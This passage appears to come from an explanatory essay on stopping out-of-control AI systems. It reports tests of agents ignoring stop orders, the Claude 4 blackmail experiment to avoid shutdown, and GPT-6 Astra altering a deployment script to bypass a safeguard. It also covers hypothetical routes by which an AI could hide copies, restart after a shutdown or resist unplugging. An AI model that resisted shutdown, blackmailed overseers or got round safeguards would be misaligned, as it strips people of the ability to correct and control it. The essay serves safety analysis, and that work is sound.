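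Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the collection of tasks. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the collection with the highest rate. For the last column, the researchers planted a fake stop order in data the agent read during its task, and gave the agent no way to check whether the order was real.

| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped by a fake order |
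|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A system may ignore a genuine request to stop because it cannot tell that the request is genuine. When Claude Fable 5 had no way to check, it disregarded 23% of the real requests but obeyed only one of the 32 fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the real requests, but also most of the fakes. Once Fable 5 could check, it almost always obeyed real requests, so some of its earlier disobedience may have been reasonable caution. Before anyone needs to order a stop, a utility should therefore give its agent a way to verify such orders.

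Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and then kept working. In sessions recorded from real developers, this made up 61% of the failures, though less than 1% of all responses. Many of the stated reasons for continuing concerned unfinished work. When a message told Kimi K3 to stop because it had nearly used up its computing budget, the model treated this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the other two collections, most failures involved no explicit refusal. The model issued its next command, so a monitor that checks only for refusals would miss these failures.

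Even a low failure rate matters when there are many agents. If each of 300 agents at the utility had a 0.3% chance of ignoring an order to stop, and their failures were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one carried on. Copies of one model in the same situation probably don't fail independently, which would make it more likely that all of them stop, but also more likely that many carry on.

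Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and recorded only their immediate response to one request, so the tests don't show whether asking again would have helped. They also point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant.

Older experiments suggest that this is a real concern. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts one in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In Anthropic's wider study, according to *The Law of Stop*, leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Such blackmail would be harder to notice than a refusal to obey a shutdown command, because the only outward sign might be that nobody gives the command.

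### Two hard cases

Suppose the utility's agent has orders to start a pump before morning, but an engineer has locked the pump for maintenance. If the agent sends the same start command every minute, that isn't meaningful resistance, because a program stuck in a loop would do the same and the lock holds. If the agent switches to an account that can override the lock, it has defeated a safeguard and could injure someone working on the pump. Getting around a restriction to finish a job is a warning sign, but it isn't the same as refusing to be stopped, since the agent might still stop at once if the engineer told it to.

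OpenAI describes a similar case in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. In a simulation based on work inside the company, a user asked the model to deploy emergency changes that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so the model altered the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again. It was obeying the user while overriding a rule that other people had made. OpenAI gave this behaviour its second-highest severity rating, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. It reserves the highest rating for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and found no such actions by Astra.

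Such behaviour was rare in the simulation, where Astra received one of the two highest ratings in 34 of 54,218 tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. The behaviour was much more common in another OpenAI test, where Astra persisted against the spirit of a restriction in 19% of runs, mostly in low-stakes situations. Clearer rules help here too. In simulated security exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

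Newer models are sometimes less restrained than older ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but harder to monitor, because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. This makes Astra's lower count of violations somewhat less trustworthy.

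A group of agents can appear to resist being stopped even when none of them is resisting. Suppose each pumping station has its own agent, with orders to maintain local pressure. Engineers close a valve to isolate a burst main, and the pressure drops nearby. One agent speeds up its pumps, another opens a bypass, and water pours into the burst main again. To the operators this looks like an organised defence, but each agent is only maintaining its local pressure. Gruetzemacher calls this "emergent autonomous dynamics" and classes it as accidental, because it results from the system's complexity rather than a strategy.

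The engineers can check for resistance by suspending the agents at the neighbouring stations. If the water stops and those agents stay suspended, nothing was acting to keep water flowing to the burst main. If agents elsewhere restart them, the engineers are facing resistance.

Agents can also begin to coordinate without planning to. OpenAI gave models a browsing task in a setting with a message board, where planted messages urged them to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face rebuilt their message board after engineers had erased it. Coordination that begins by accident can therefore defeat a repair, and people then need the measures meant for adversaries, even if they can't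 find one.

### Whether intent matters

Gruetzemacher's adversarial class depends on intent, which is hard to establish even in a laboratory. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests in which a very small model had to choose between continuing and stopping. The paper calls a preference for continuing "self-preservation-like", but adds that this preference doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention.

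To choose a response, people mostly need to know how the system behaves. Bacteria have no intentions, but they evolve resistance to antibiotics, and a doctor who sees a drug fail changes the treatment. A quick reset is dangerous because the system adapts to the repair, which it may do because it is hostile or because it is pursuing a harmless task. Adaptation would therefore be a better way to define the adversarial class than intent.

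Intent matters more for predicting what the system will do next. An agent that resists only to finish a task has no reason to keep resisting once the task is cancelled. The results of Biyani and colleagues fit this idea. Of their six kinds of request, telling the agent that someone had cancelled its task led to the fewest failures in all three collections. In the developer sessions, the failure rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. So it seems worth cancelling an agent's task as well as telling the agent to stop. If the agent had aims of its own, cancelling the task might make no difference, though the agent could pretend it did.

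Judging by behaviour misses a system that hasn't yet had occasion to resist. The agent with the spare credentials may behave perfectly well until someone revokes its access. A utility can test for this by revoking the agent's access at a quiet time and checking that it is locked out. Such a test might have exposed the second set of credentials, unless the agent recognised the test and waited for it to end.

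### Choosing a response without knowing the cause

In a real emergency, officials may have to act before anyone has run such checks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which the research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025. The participants, who included current and former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the advisers learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading worldwide and have begun to take control of factories.

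Identifying the attacker became a central difficulty because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, participants said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should try to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks.

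Participants also wanted a way to find out whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on purpose. They couldn't determine this even after learning that AI agents were responsible, because the agents never communicated and their motives remained unknown. But participants thought that, whoever was responsible, it made sense to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and make plans to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

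Four runs of one scenario are weak evidence of how a government would behave. The participants also knew they were in an exercise about advanced AI, so they may have suspected a rogue AI sooner than officials would in a real crisis.

Isolating a data centre has another advantage, which is that it produces evidence. Suppose investigators think there is a 2% chance that they are dealing with an adversarial system. They expect an adversary to return by another route half the time, while an ordinary fault would seem to do so only 1% of the time. If the trouble does return by another route, the probability of an adversary becomes

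(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

or about 51%. If everything stays quiet, the probability falls only to about 1%, because an adversary might well be waiting. With these invented numbers, a countermove tells the investigators a great deal and silence tells them rather little.

### How likely a takeover must be to justify a shutdown

A probability of 1% might still justify drastic action. Suppose a shutdown costs C, and a takeover would cause a loss of L. If a takeover is under way, the shutdown stops it with probability s. Let p be the probability that a takeover is really under way. Without the shutdown, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is C + p(1 − s)L. The shutdown is worth it if the second figure is smaller, which means that

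p > C/(sL)

Suppose a shutdown costs $50 billion and a takeover would cost $5 trillion. The threshold is 1% if the shutdown is certain to work and 5% if it works only one time in five.

If the government acted whenever the probability of a takeover was exactly 1%, it would order an average of 99 needless shutdowns for every takeover it stopped. The hundred shutdowns would cost $5 trillion in total, as much as the takeover, so the government would just break even. The formula leaves out the effect on public trust. Voters seem unlikely to tolerate even three such shutdowns, and the people who operate the switches might not obey after the second false alarm.

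The formula also leaves out time. In the first hour, officials might put p at 2% and be sure that a shutdown would work, which puts p above the threshold of 1%. A week later, new evidence might have raised p to 4%. But if the system has spread in the meantime and a shutdown now works only one time in five, the threshold is 5%. Under the formula, officials should shut the system down in the first hour but not a week later, even though new evidence has doubled p.

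The cost of the shutdown is uncertain. Participants in the exercise by Smith and colleagues expected their emergency measures to have significant side effects on society but didn't know how large. They also weren't sure that the government could carry out a large shutdown. A failed attempt might make matters worse by provoking an adversary or cutting off the people trying to contain it. The formula considers only one option, and a cheaper one may be available. If the probability of a takeover were 0.2%, isolating a few data centres for $1 billion would be worthwhile even with only a one-in-ten chance of stopping it.

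The cost of a takeover is even harder to estimate. If we replace $5 trillion with $550 trillion, the figure at the top of Apollo Research's scale, a shutdown that is certain to work becomes worthwhile once the probability of a takeover reaches about 0.009%. Nobody can estimate that probability so precisely during an emergency. With losses this large, almost any suspicion would justify a shutdown under the formula, so officials would also need a minimum standard of evidence.

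Gruetzemacher suggests using the damage an incident has caused as the trigger instead. Ideally, the threshold for each class of measures would roughly equal the damage those measures would themselves cause, so a government would hold back the $50 billion shutdown until the incident had done about $50 billion of damage. That may work for accidents, whose past damage is some guide to what they will do next. But the response to an adversary could then come far too late, as it would have at the captured utility, where the agent did almost no damage before it was hard to remove.

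Gruetzemacher's demand for extremely confident verification before a Class 2 shutdown is easier to defend. If the shutdown cost $2.5 trillion and the takeover $5 trillion, the threshold would be 50% even if the shutdown were certain to work. He also recommends preparing society for a shutdown, for example by making food and medical supplies more robust and adding spare capacity to the power system. Besides saving lives, this would make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. If preparation cut the cost of the $50 billion shutdown to $10 billion, the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.2%.

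## Dependence on electricity, data centres and the internet

A shutdown can work only because AI systems run on computers and computers run on electricity. Many people think this settles the matter: if an AI gets out of hand, somebody can unplug it. The argument is a good one as far as it goes, but it needs five premises, and people rarely state more than the first:

1. The AI needs electricity and computers.
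2. People control the electricity and the computers.
3. People can find out what to cut.
4. They would be willing to cut it.
5. The AI could not restore what they had cut.

All five hold for most software failures. For example, a billing program running in a single data centre might start sending every customer the same invoice a thousand times. Someone at the company would notice and ask the hosting firm to switch off the server, and the invoices would stop.

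We can imagine a much more capable AI system, the scattered system, that has copied itself into 40 data centres in several countries and starts a new copy whenever it loses one. None of the AI systems in the incidents described earlier got this far. But the argument that unplugging rules out a takeover works only if its premises also hold for the scattered system.

### How much power an AI needs

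The largest AI data centres can draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research group that studies satellite images and permits, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computing hardware at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle can draw about 1,037 megawatts, and that at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the second largest, 946. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The data centre figures are capacities, so actual use may be lower, and they exclude cooling. With Epoch's standard allowance for cooling and other overheads, the peak for Colossus 2 would be about 1,300 megawatts.

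Nobody could hide a site of that size, but a single copy of an AI model needs far less power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, a common type of AI chip. It uses about 850 watts for each H100's worth of computing, roughly as much as a microwave oven. The number of chips needed to run one copy varies by model. A copy that needed 16 H100s would draw about 14 kilowatts, and Colossus 2 could run almost 70,000 such copies at once.

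The scattered system needs electricity, as the billing program does, but how much it needs depends on whether it is trying to act or only to survive. Without the largest sites it could do very little, because one copy can do only a tiny fraction of the work of 70,000. It would still survive as long as 16 suitable chips were running somewhere. People might therefore be able to stop the harm by cutting off only the big sites, but they would have to reach every copy to get rid of the system.

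### Who holds the switch

Any one of three parties can stop the billing program. The company can end it remotely, the hosting firm can turn off the server, and a technician can pull out the cable.

Cutting off a data centre's public electricity supply from outside the building usually doesn't shut it down immediately, because it has backup power. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), an engineering study of power grids and the internet, describes the backup sequence. Batteries typically carry the load for 5 to 10 minutes while generators start. The generators then run on fuel stored at the site. The industry standard requires enough fuel for 12 hours, and one very large operator says it has up to 48 hours' worth. After that, the site depends on fuel deliveries. Most operators use diesel generators, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel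 management* (2026).

If a government cut the public electricity supply to one of the scattered system's data centres and did nothing else, the system might have between half a day and two days to respond, which is probably plenty of time to start a copy somewhere else. It would be better to disconnect the network first and then have somebody in the building stop the generators.

Some data centres also have their own power plants. To get Colossus 2 running quickly, its owner installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and has added a large battery facility. The grid company might not be able to shut down such a site, although the owner still could. The site also still depends on people to supply the gas. Texas lost much of its power in February 2021 partly because generators ran out of fuel.

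People's control over the switches also depends on how the switches work. At the captured utility, the agent decides which districts get power, and the breaker that feeds its own servers may be among the equipment it operates. An engineer who clicks "disconnect" is then only sending a request to the agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes that all large power plants and distribution systems keep a physical rapid-shutdown mechanism that a cyberattack alone can't bypass. Restarting would require two people to identify themselves in person. Gruetzemacher presents this as an example that experts would still have to work out in detail. The advantage is that nobody has to outwit the AI, since even a capable system can't use software to override a switch that has no connection to a computer.

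### What a long blackout does to data centres and networks

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is the best recent test of backup power. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the Portuguese grid returned after 12 hours and the Spanish one after 16, which was considered a masterstroke for a failure of that size. A Spanish data centre with only the required 12 hours of fuel, and no deliveries, would have lost power four hours before the grid returned. But at least eight operators kept their data centres in the region running, either because they had more fuel or their local supply returned early.

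The core of the internet kept working too. In *When the Lights Went Out*, Hohlfeld describes a study of four large internet exchange points, where networks connect to pass traffic to each other. Traffic there fell by 33% to 70% within minutes, then settled at about the level of a normal night. The routers were still working, but millions of people could no longer get online.

Generators can also fail before the fuel runs out. Some hours into the blackout, the diesel generators at one major data centre began to fail, and parts of the building lost power. This disrupted global internet routing more than the collapse of two national grids had. A site's stated hours of backup are therefore a rough guide to how long it will keep running.

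Mobile phone networks did much worse. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) compared the four Portuguese operators. DIGI's customers fared worst, with more than 90% losing all signal within four hours. At MEO, which had larger and more widely spread battery reserves, the share without signal peaked at just over 16%. Across the country, more than a third of mobile users had no service that evening.

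For the first half day or so, a blackout could well hamper the people coordinating a response more than the AI. The servers are in the buildings with the best generators, while the responders rely on phones that may stop working the same afternoon. This is a problem for any plan to stop an AI system by cutting its power.

In a much longer blackout, the data centres would shut down as well. *What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 report for the German parliament by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, examines a power failure across several German states that lasts at least two weeks. In its scenario, some telephone and data services fail immediately and others within a few days. Backup power for important communications equipment runs out after hours or days. Restoring service over a wide area is almost impossible, because thousands of batteries need charging and thousands of fuel tanks need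 refilling while most petrol stations are not working. A data centre with a contract for fuel deliveries might not receive them in those conditions unless the authorities gave it priority over hospitals.

The report is 15 years old and predates AI data centres with their own turbines. Still, judging by its account, an ordinary data centre seems unlikely to get through two weeks. Petermann and colleagues also thought that the supply of vital goods would break down after only a few days, and that the collapse of society as a whole would be almost impossible to prevent.

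### When an AI brings down the grid

An AI agent that crashes the grid it runs on may stop itself, in which case the failure is self-limiting in the strict sense. If the agent ran in a Spanish data centre with 12 hours of backup fuel and caused a blackout like the one in 2025, it would lose its own power that night.

A blackout wouldn't always shut down an AI agent, because many blackouts end before backup power runs out. Shreedhar and colleagues list eight documented grid failures, only four of which left customers without power for more than 12 hours. In November 2006 the continental European grid split into three parts and 15 million households lost power, but conditions were normal again in under two hours. An agent running in a data centre with a full tank of diesel would have been barely affected. A blackout in one region also doesn't affect copies in another, and a site with its own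 working turbines might keep running throughout.

The most troublesome exception is that people would turn the power back on. They urgently need it for things like hospitals and water pumps, and would probably start restoring it before anyone knew what had caused the blackout. When the electricity returns, servers start up and reload the software they were running before, including the agent, much as the faulty settings came back with every nightly backup. The blackout therefore only interrupts the failure unless investigators find and remove the agent in the hours before power returns.

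A capable AI with its own aims would have a strong reason to keep the grid running for as long as it needed the power. This makes it less likely that an AI would deliberately cause a global blackout before it could manage without the grid. Dependence on electricity does little to limit an AI that controls the grid, such as the agent at the captured utility, which cuts off some districts while supplying its own servers.

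### How long an AI would last without people

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes once argued with an online commenter about how long AI systems would survive with no people left to run the power stations. The commenter thought that robots, solar cells and chips all depend on human industry, and would stop working within weeks or months if modern civilisation disappeared.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at the same moment, a premise he said need not be realistic. An AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann remains, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and another panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair each other. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks, given that solar cells can last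 30 years and chips reportedly last decades.

One commenter pointed to the power stations, arguing that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. The commenter cited two Reddit threads, one of them from a forum on surviving zombies, as evidence.

Byrnes pointed out that he had put the solar panel in the story so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He conceded that home solar systems are often wired to switch off when the grid goes down. But he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and other common parts, and that his hypothetical AI could too. The commenter admitted missing that the AI was off the grid. Given that assumption, the commenter agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, "painfully and slowly", and that it would threaten humanity's existence if its aims were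 misaligned.

The two had been arguing about different power sources, and each was more or less right about their own. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, so the estimate that it would fail "within days" is a guess, though a reasonable one. The Iberian grid collapsed while fully staffed, and its operators needed most of a day to restart it.

The solar panel in Byrnes's story needs more scrutiny. A household panel is rated at roughly 400 watts but delivers perhaps 70 on average, because of nights and clouds. Each H100's worth of computing takes 850 watts, so even one chip would need about 12 panels, plus batteries for the night. If a copy of the AI needed 16 such chips, it would take about 200 panels, enough to cover the roofs of perhaps ten houses. That doesn't refute Byrnes, since the robots in his story have a whole street to themselves and nobody to stop them,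 but two robots would have to install a lot of panels and batteries before the first night.

After the misunderstanding was cleared up, Byrnes and the commenter still disagreed about how much computing power the first AI systems capable of transforming the world would need. The commenter expected them to need far more than Byrnes did. Systems that need a site like Colossus 2 also need people to run a gas supply, while a system that can run on one chip needs very little. The commenter also argued that the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy to do without people, which takes time and would have to happen before the AI could kill everyone. Byrnes agreed that it would be a long time before the AI could make new chips. Whether AI systems could ever become self-sufficient in this way depends largely on what they can do with machines.

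### Finding what to cut

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI would rely on, and calls them survival dependencies:

- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production, such as factories
- the generation and distribution of power

He orders them roughly by how much harm people would suffer if they shut each one down, from least to most. He thinks that a system operating worldwide needs all five, but that some of them might be enough to keep it running in one place or region.

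The dependencies also differ in how quickly their loss takes effect. Cutting a network link works within a second, and cutting the power works once the batteries and fuel run out. Closing every chip factory in the world would not affect the scattered system for years, because its existing chips would keep working. In an emergency, people would therefore have to rely mostly on networks, data centres and power. The two kinds of infrastructure whose loss takes longest to have an effect matter more for whether the AI can last.

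To stop a system, people first have to know where it is. The billing company can find the address on its monthly invoice. Vox reports that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, so running in several places isn't unusual or sinister. Their developers know which data centres they use and can stop the models everywhere. If a system had copied itself without permission, no one would have a list of its locations.

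Satellite images would be of limited help. Epoch AI generally tracks sites of about 100 megawatts or more and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. A copy using 14 kilowatts would be invisible among the ordinary customers of a medium-sized data centre.

Even a good search could easily miss a copy. Suppose investigators have a 95% chance of finding each of the 40 copies, and finding one doesn't affect their chance of finding another. They would find all 40 only about 13% of the time. With a 99% chance, they would still miss at least one about a third of the time. The real odds may be better, since payment records or network traffic from one copy can lead to others, or worse, since the system can move during the search.

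Gruetzemacher warns that the authorities can't assume an AI depends on infrastructure they can reach, because it may have spread to consumer devices. They might then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which would greatly harm people who have nothing to do with the AI. He also describes a short window after a capable system escapes and before it sets up spare copies, when it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. Unplugging it then may be as simple as people imagine.

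The window is useful only if somebody recognises what has happened. In the crisis exercise that Smith and colleagues ran, a week passed before the president's advisers learned that AI agents were behind the attack.

### Whether people would cut it, and whether it would stay cut

The billing company loses money every hour its program runs, so it has no reason to hesitate before shutting it down. Shutting down a large shared site is a harder decision. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and its owner, SpaceXAI, so switching off the site to stop one customer's agent would stop everyone else's work too. For the scattered system, the owners of 40 sites would each have to make this decision, and each could reasonably think its own site was unlikely to be the important one.

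An outage in one country might also be necessary to protect people in another, and the first country's government would have to explain this to voters without power. If that government refused to cooperate, Gruetzemacher writes, the only alternative would be to violate the country's sovereignty.

Willingness to act also falls as the measures move from shutting down data centres to shutting down networks and then electricity. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains rely on it, and he considers losing electricity even more dangerous. As people rely more on AI systems for essential services, shutting down even the data centres will do more harm.

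An AI could try to make people less willing to shut it down, which would not require it to disable the off switch. It might threaten to damage something, as the agent at the captured utility could, or persuade people that it was no longer dangerous.

Even if people overcome all this and shut the system down, it might come back as soon as they restore the power or the network. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might prepare by hiding pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that checks for signs that life is returning to normal, such as news that the emergency is over. The program would then reassemble the pieces and restart the AI. He concedes that the revived system would be very slow because it would have to run across scattered, badly connected machines.

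This is speculation and assumes the AI had the skill and time to prepare. A copy on a forgotten server needs no such planning, and even the billing program would start up again if nobody had deleted it.

One remedy is to restore the power but leave the networks off, so that any surviving copies remain isolated while people look for them. Gruetzemacher also suggests that data centres could restart in a safe mode that lets engineers check the machines before normal operation resumes. The surest method would be to replace the computers and network equipment entirely, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival. The AI would presumably keep quiet, and after a few weeks with no sign of it, people would be very tempted to reconnect everything.

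### Three last resorts

If people can't find all the copies, they might try to act against computers everywhere. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, assesses three ways to do so. It assumes an AI that has spread or is about to spread around the world and presents an imminent and catastrophic danger. It covers only measures that the United States could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centres, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better whenever people know which ones to target.

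The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could be enough to destroy small components. But the pulse would be near full strength only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

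Nobody knows how much equipment inside buildings the pulse would damage. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and concrete and masonry also help, so large data centres may be among the better protected targets. Power lines are much more exposed. An attack might therefore wreck the grid but leave many servers intact. An AI with backups or shielded machines could then recover, while people would have lost the computers, telephones and electricity they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and respond accordingly. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, but these problems seem to justify a stronger conclusion.

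The second option is to shut down the global internet, so that the AI couldn't spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers several ways of doing this:

| Method | How it would work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The largest backbone companies stop telling other networks how to reach them | The US would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad |
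| Domain names | The root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses go offline | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly |
| Physical links | Crews disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,500 active exchange points, and satellites, domestic links and private lines would remain |

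Shutting down the domain name system could cut off most of the public from the internet while hardly slowing down a capable AI, because the system exists mainly to let people use names, which they find easier to remember than numbers. It still looks like the easiest target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States.

Disconnecting cables would do more. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, along with important groups of undersea cables, would disrupt most internet traffic. Some traffic would still get through. Shreedhar and colleagues tested this on a small scale by withdrawing their own experimental routes from one site after another and watching where the traffic for about 405,000 internet addresses went. Most of it moved to the nearest remaining sites, and some moved thousands of kilometres.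 An AI could send its copies short instructions over a slow connection, although sending a whole copy of a large model would take far longer.

A shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and utilities. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it without using the internet to organise the search.

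The third option is to use AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised program, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search computers for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would need to be good at breaking into computers. The vermin would also have to keep changing to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. People would want a built-in off switch to shut the vermin down afterwards, but the rogue AI might be able to use it to destroy the vermin easily.

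A program built to hunt a rogue AI would have an advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres to work with, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. People would want to restrict the hunter, but the restrictions might make it too weak to win. Without restrictions, people might have to shut down the hunter as well as the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would rather use such programs after other measures had contained the AI, because the programs can't quickly cut off what the AI needs to keep running.

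Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the pulse or the internet shutdown, but still highly speculative, and he doesn't expect any of the three to be reliable. He concludes that preventing such a crisis is crucial, and that governments should agree on plans beforehand so that they can respond together at local, regional and national level instead of depending on one country's drastic action.

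Those plans would have to work without phones or the internet. Petermann and colleagues expect battery-powered radios to be among the most important ways to inform the public in a long blackout. An engineer could hear over the radio that they should go to the data centre, but would need to know already, or have on paper, which generators to stop.

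## Whether a takeover needs physical capability

An AI system on a server can't physically stop an engineer from shutting down a generator, and it can't physically restart it afterwards. Even so, it might be able to take over without an army of robots. Some of the outcomes people fear from AI may require one, but a takeover is not the most physically demanding of them.

### Damage, rule, extinction and survival

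Arguments about AI and the physical world often run together four achievements: causing physical damage, ruling people, killing everyone, and surviving without people.

An AI system needs only a connection to machines people have built to cause damage. The agent at the utility had no body, but some districts still lost power on the first night.

Human rulers rarely use their own strength to make people do what they want. A dictator may be too frail to win a fight with any of the palace guards. The dictator's physical power comes from other people, who obey partly because they expect everyone else to obey. An AI would also need such people, or control of something its subjects can't live without. It would also have to keep people from switching it off.

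To kill everyone, an AI would have to reach people in the most remote places and people hiding from it. To survive without people, it would need machines that could do all the work people now do to run, repair and eventually replace its hardware.

| Achievement | Physical means it requires | Could people supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing damage | A connection to machines that can do harm | Yes, and they often have |
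| Ruling people | Enforcers or control of something vital, and a way to avoid being switched off | Yes |
| Killing everyone | A way to reach every person on Earth | Partly, though the helpers would be among the victims |
| Surviving without people | Machines for every job that keeps the AI running | Only by building them beforehand |

An AI could survive without people, rule them or kill them, and it could do some of these without the others. The AI in Byrnes's thought experiment, with its solar panel and two robots, survives without people but has never ruled anyone. A ruler may need its subjects' labour to survive. An AI that didn't care about its own future might kill the people it depended on.

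A takeover requires only lasting rule by an AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists, without mentioning robots, what AI would have to get much better at before humanity could lose control: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of what it would take to kill everyone. In a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) explains that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. A single convincing scenario would prove the hypothesis wrong.

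The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as success. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

They examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team expected some people to survive. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction like this.
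- **Pandemics.** The team considered engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them as well.
- **Deliberate global warming.** Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but far more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable if somebody secretly produced enough of them.

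The hypothesis held for nuclear war but did rather poorly overall. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study as unable to rule out extinction by pandemic. The study calls the warming scenario "a true extinction threat", although the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

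1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to carry on without people to support it

The second and fourth are physical capabilities, and the third is largely a way to borrow physical capability from people.

### Whether extinction could happen by accident

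Vermeer writes that none of these extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". The main reason seems to be that, even after society had begun to collapse, somebody would have to take further steps to kill the survivors, steps that a malfunction would not take. A malfunction that killed enough power station workers would also tend to shut down the computers it was running on.

This is fair evidence that even terrible accidents fall short of extinction. It is weaker evidence for a distinction between accidents and takeovers, because a takeover need not kill anyone. The captured utility would easily pass Vermeer's test, since everyone in the region could survive under the agent's rule.

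The word "accident" here also refers to how the killing happens, not to how the AI came to attempt it. Vermeer allows that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". The developers would have made a mistake, but the AI would attempt the killing deliberately. That is close to what Christiano meant by "an AI accident" in the Toronto lecture.

The first requirement may also be too strict. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems built to run companies end up running the world. Once they have a robot economy and no longer need people, they use living things, including humans, as fuel and building material. Their objective is growth, and human extinction is a side effect. Few people would call this an industrial accident, because the AI systems would keep going and nobody could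 stop them.

### The Dutch surrender of 1940

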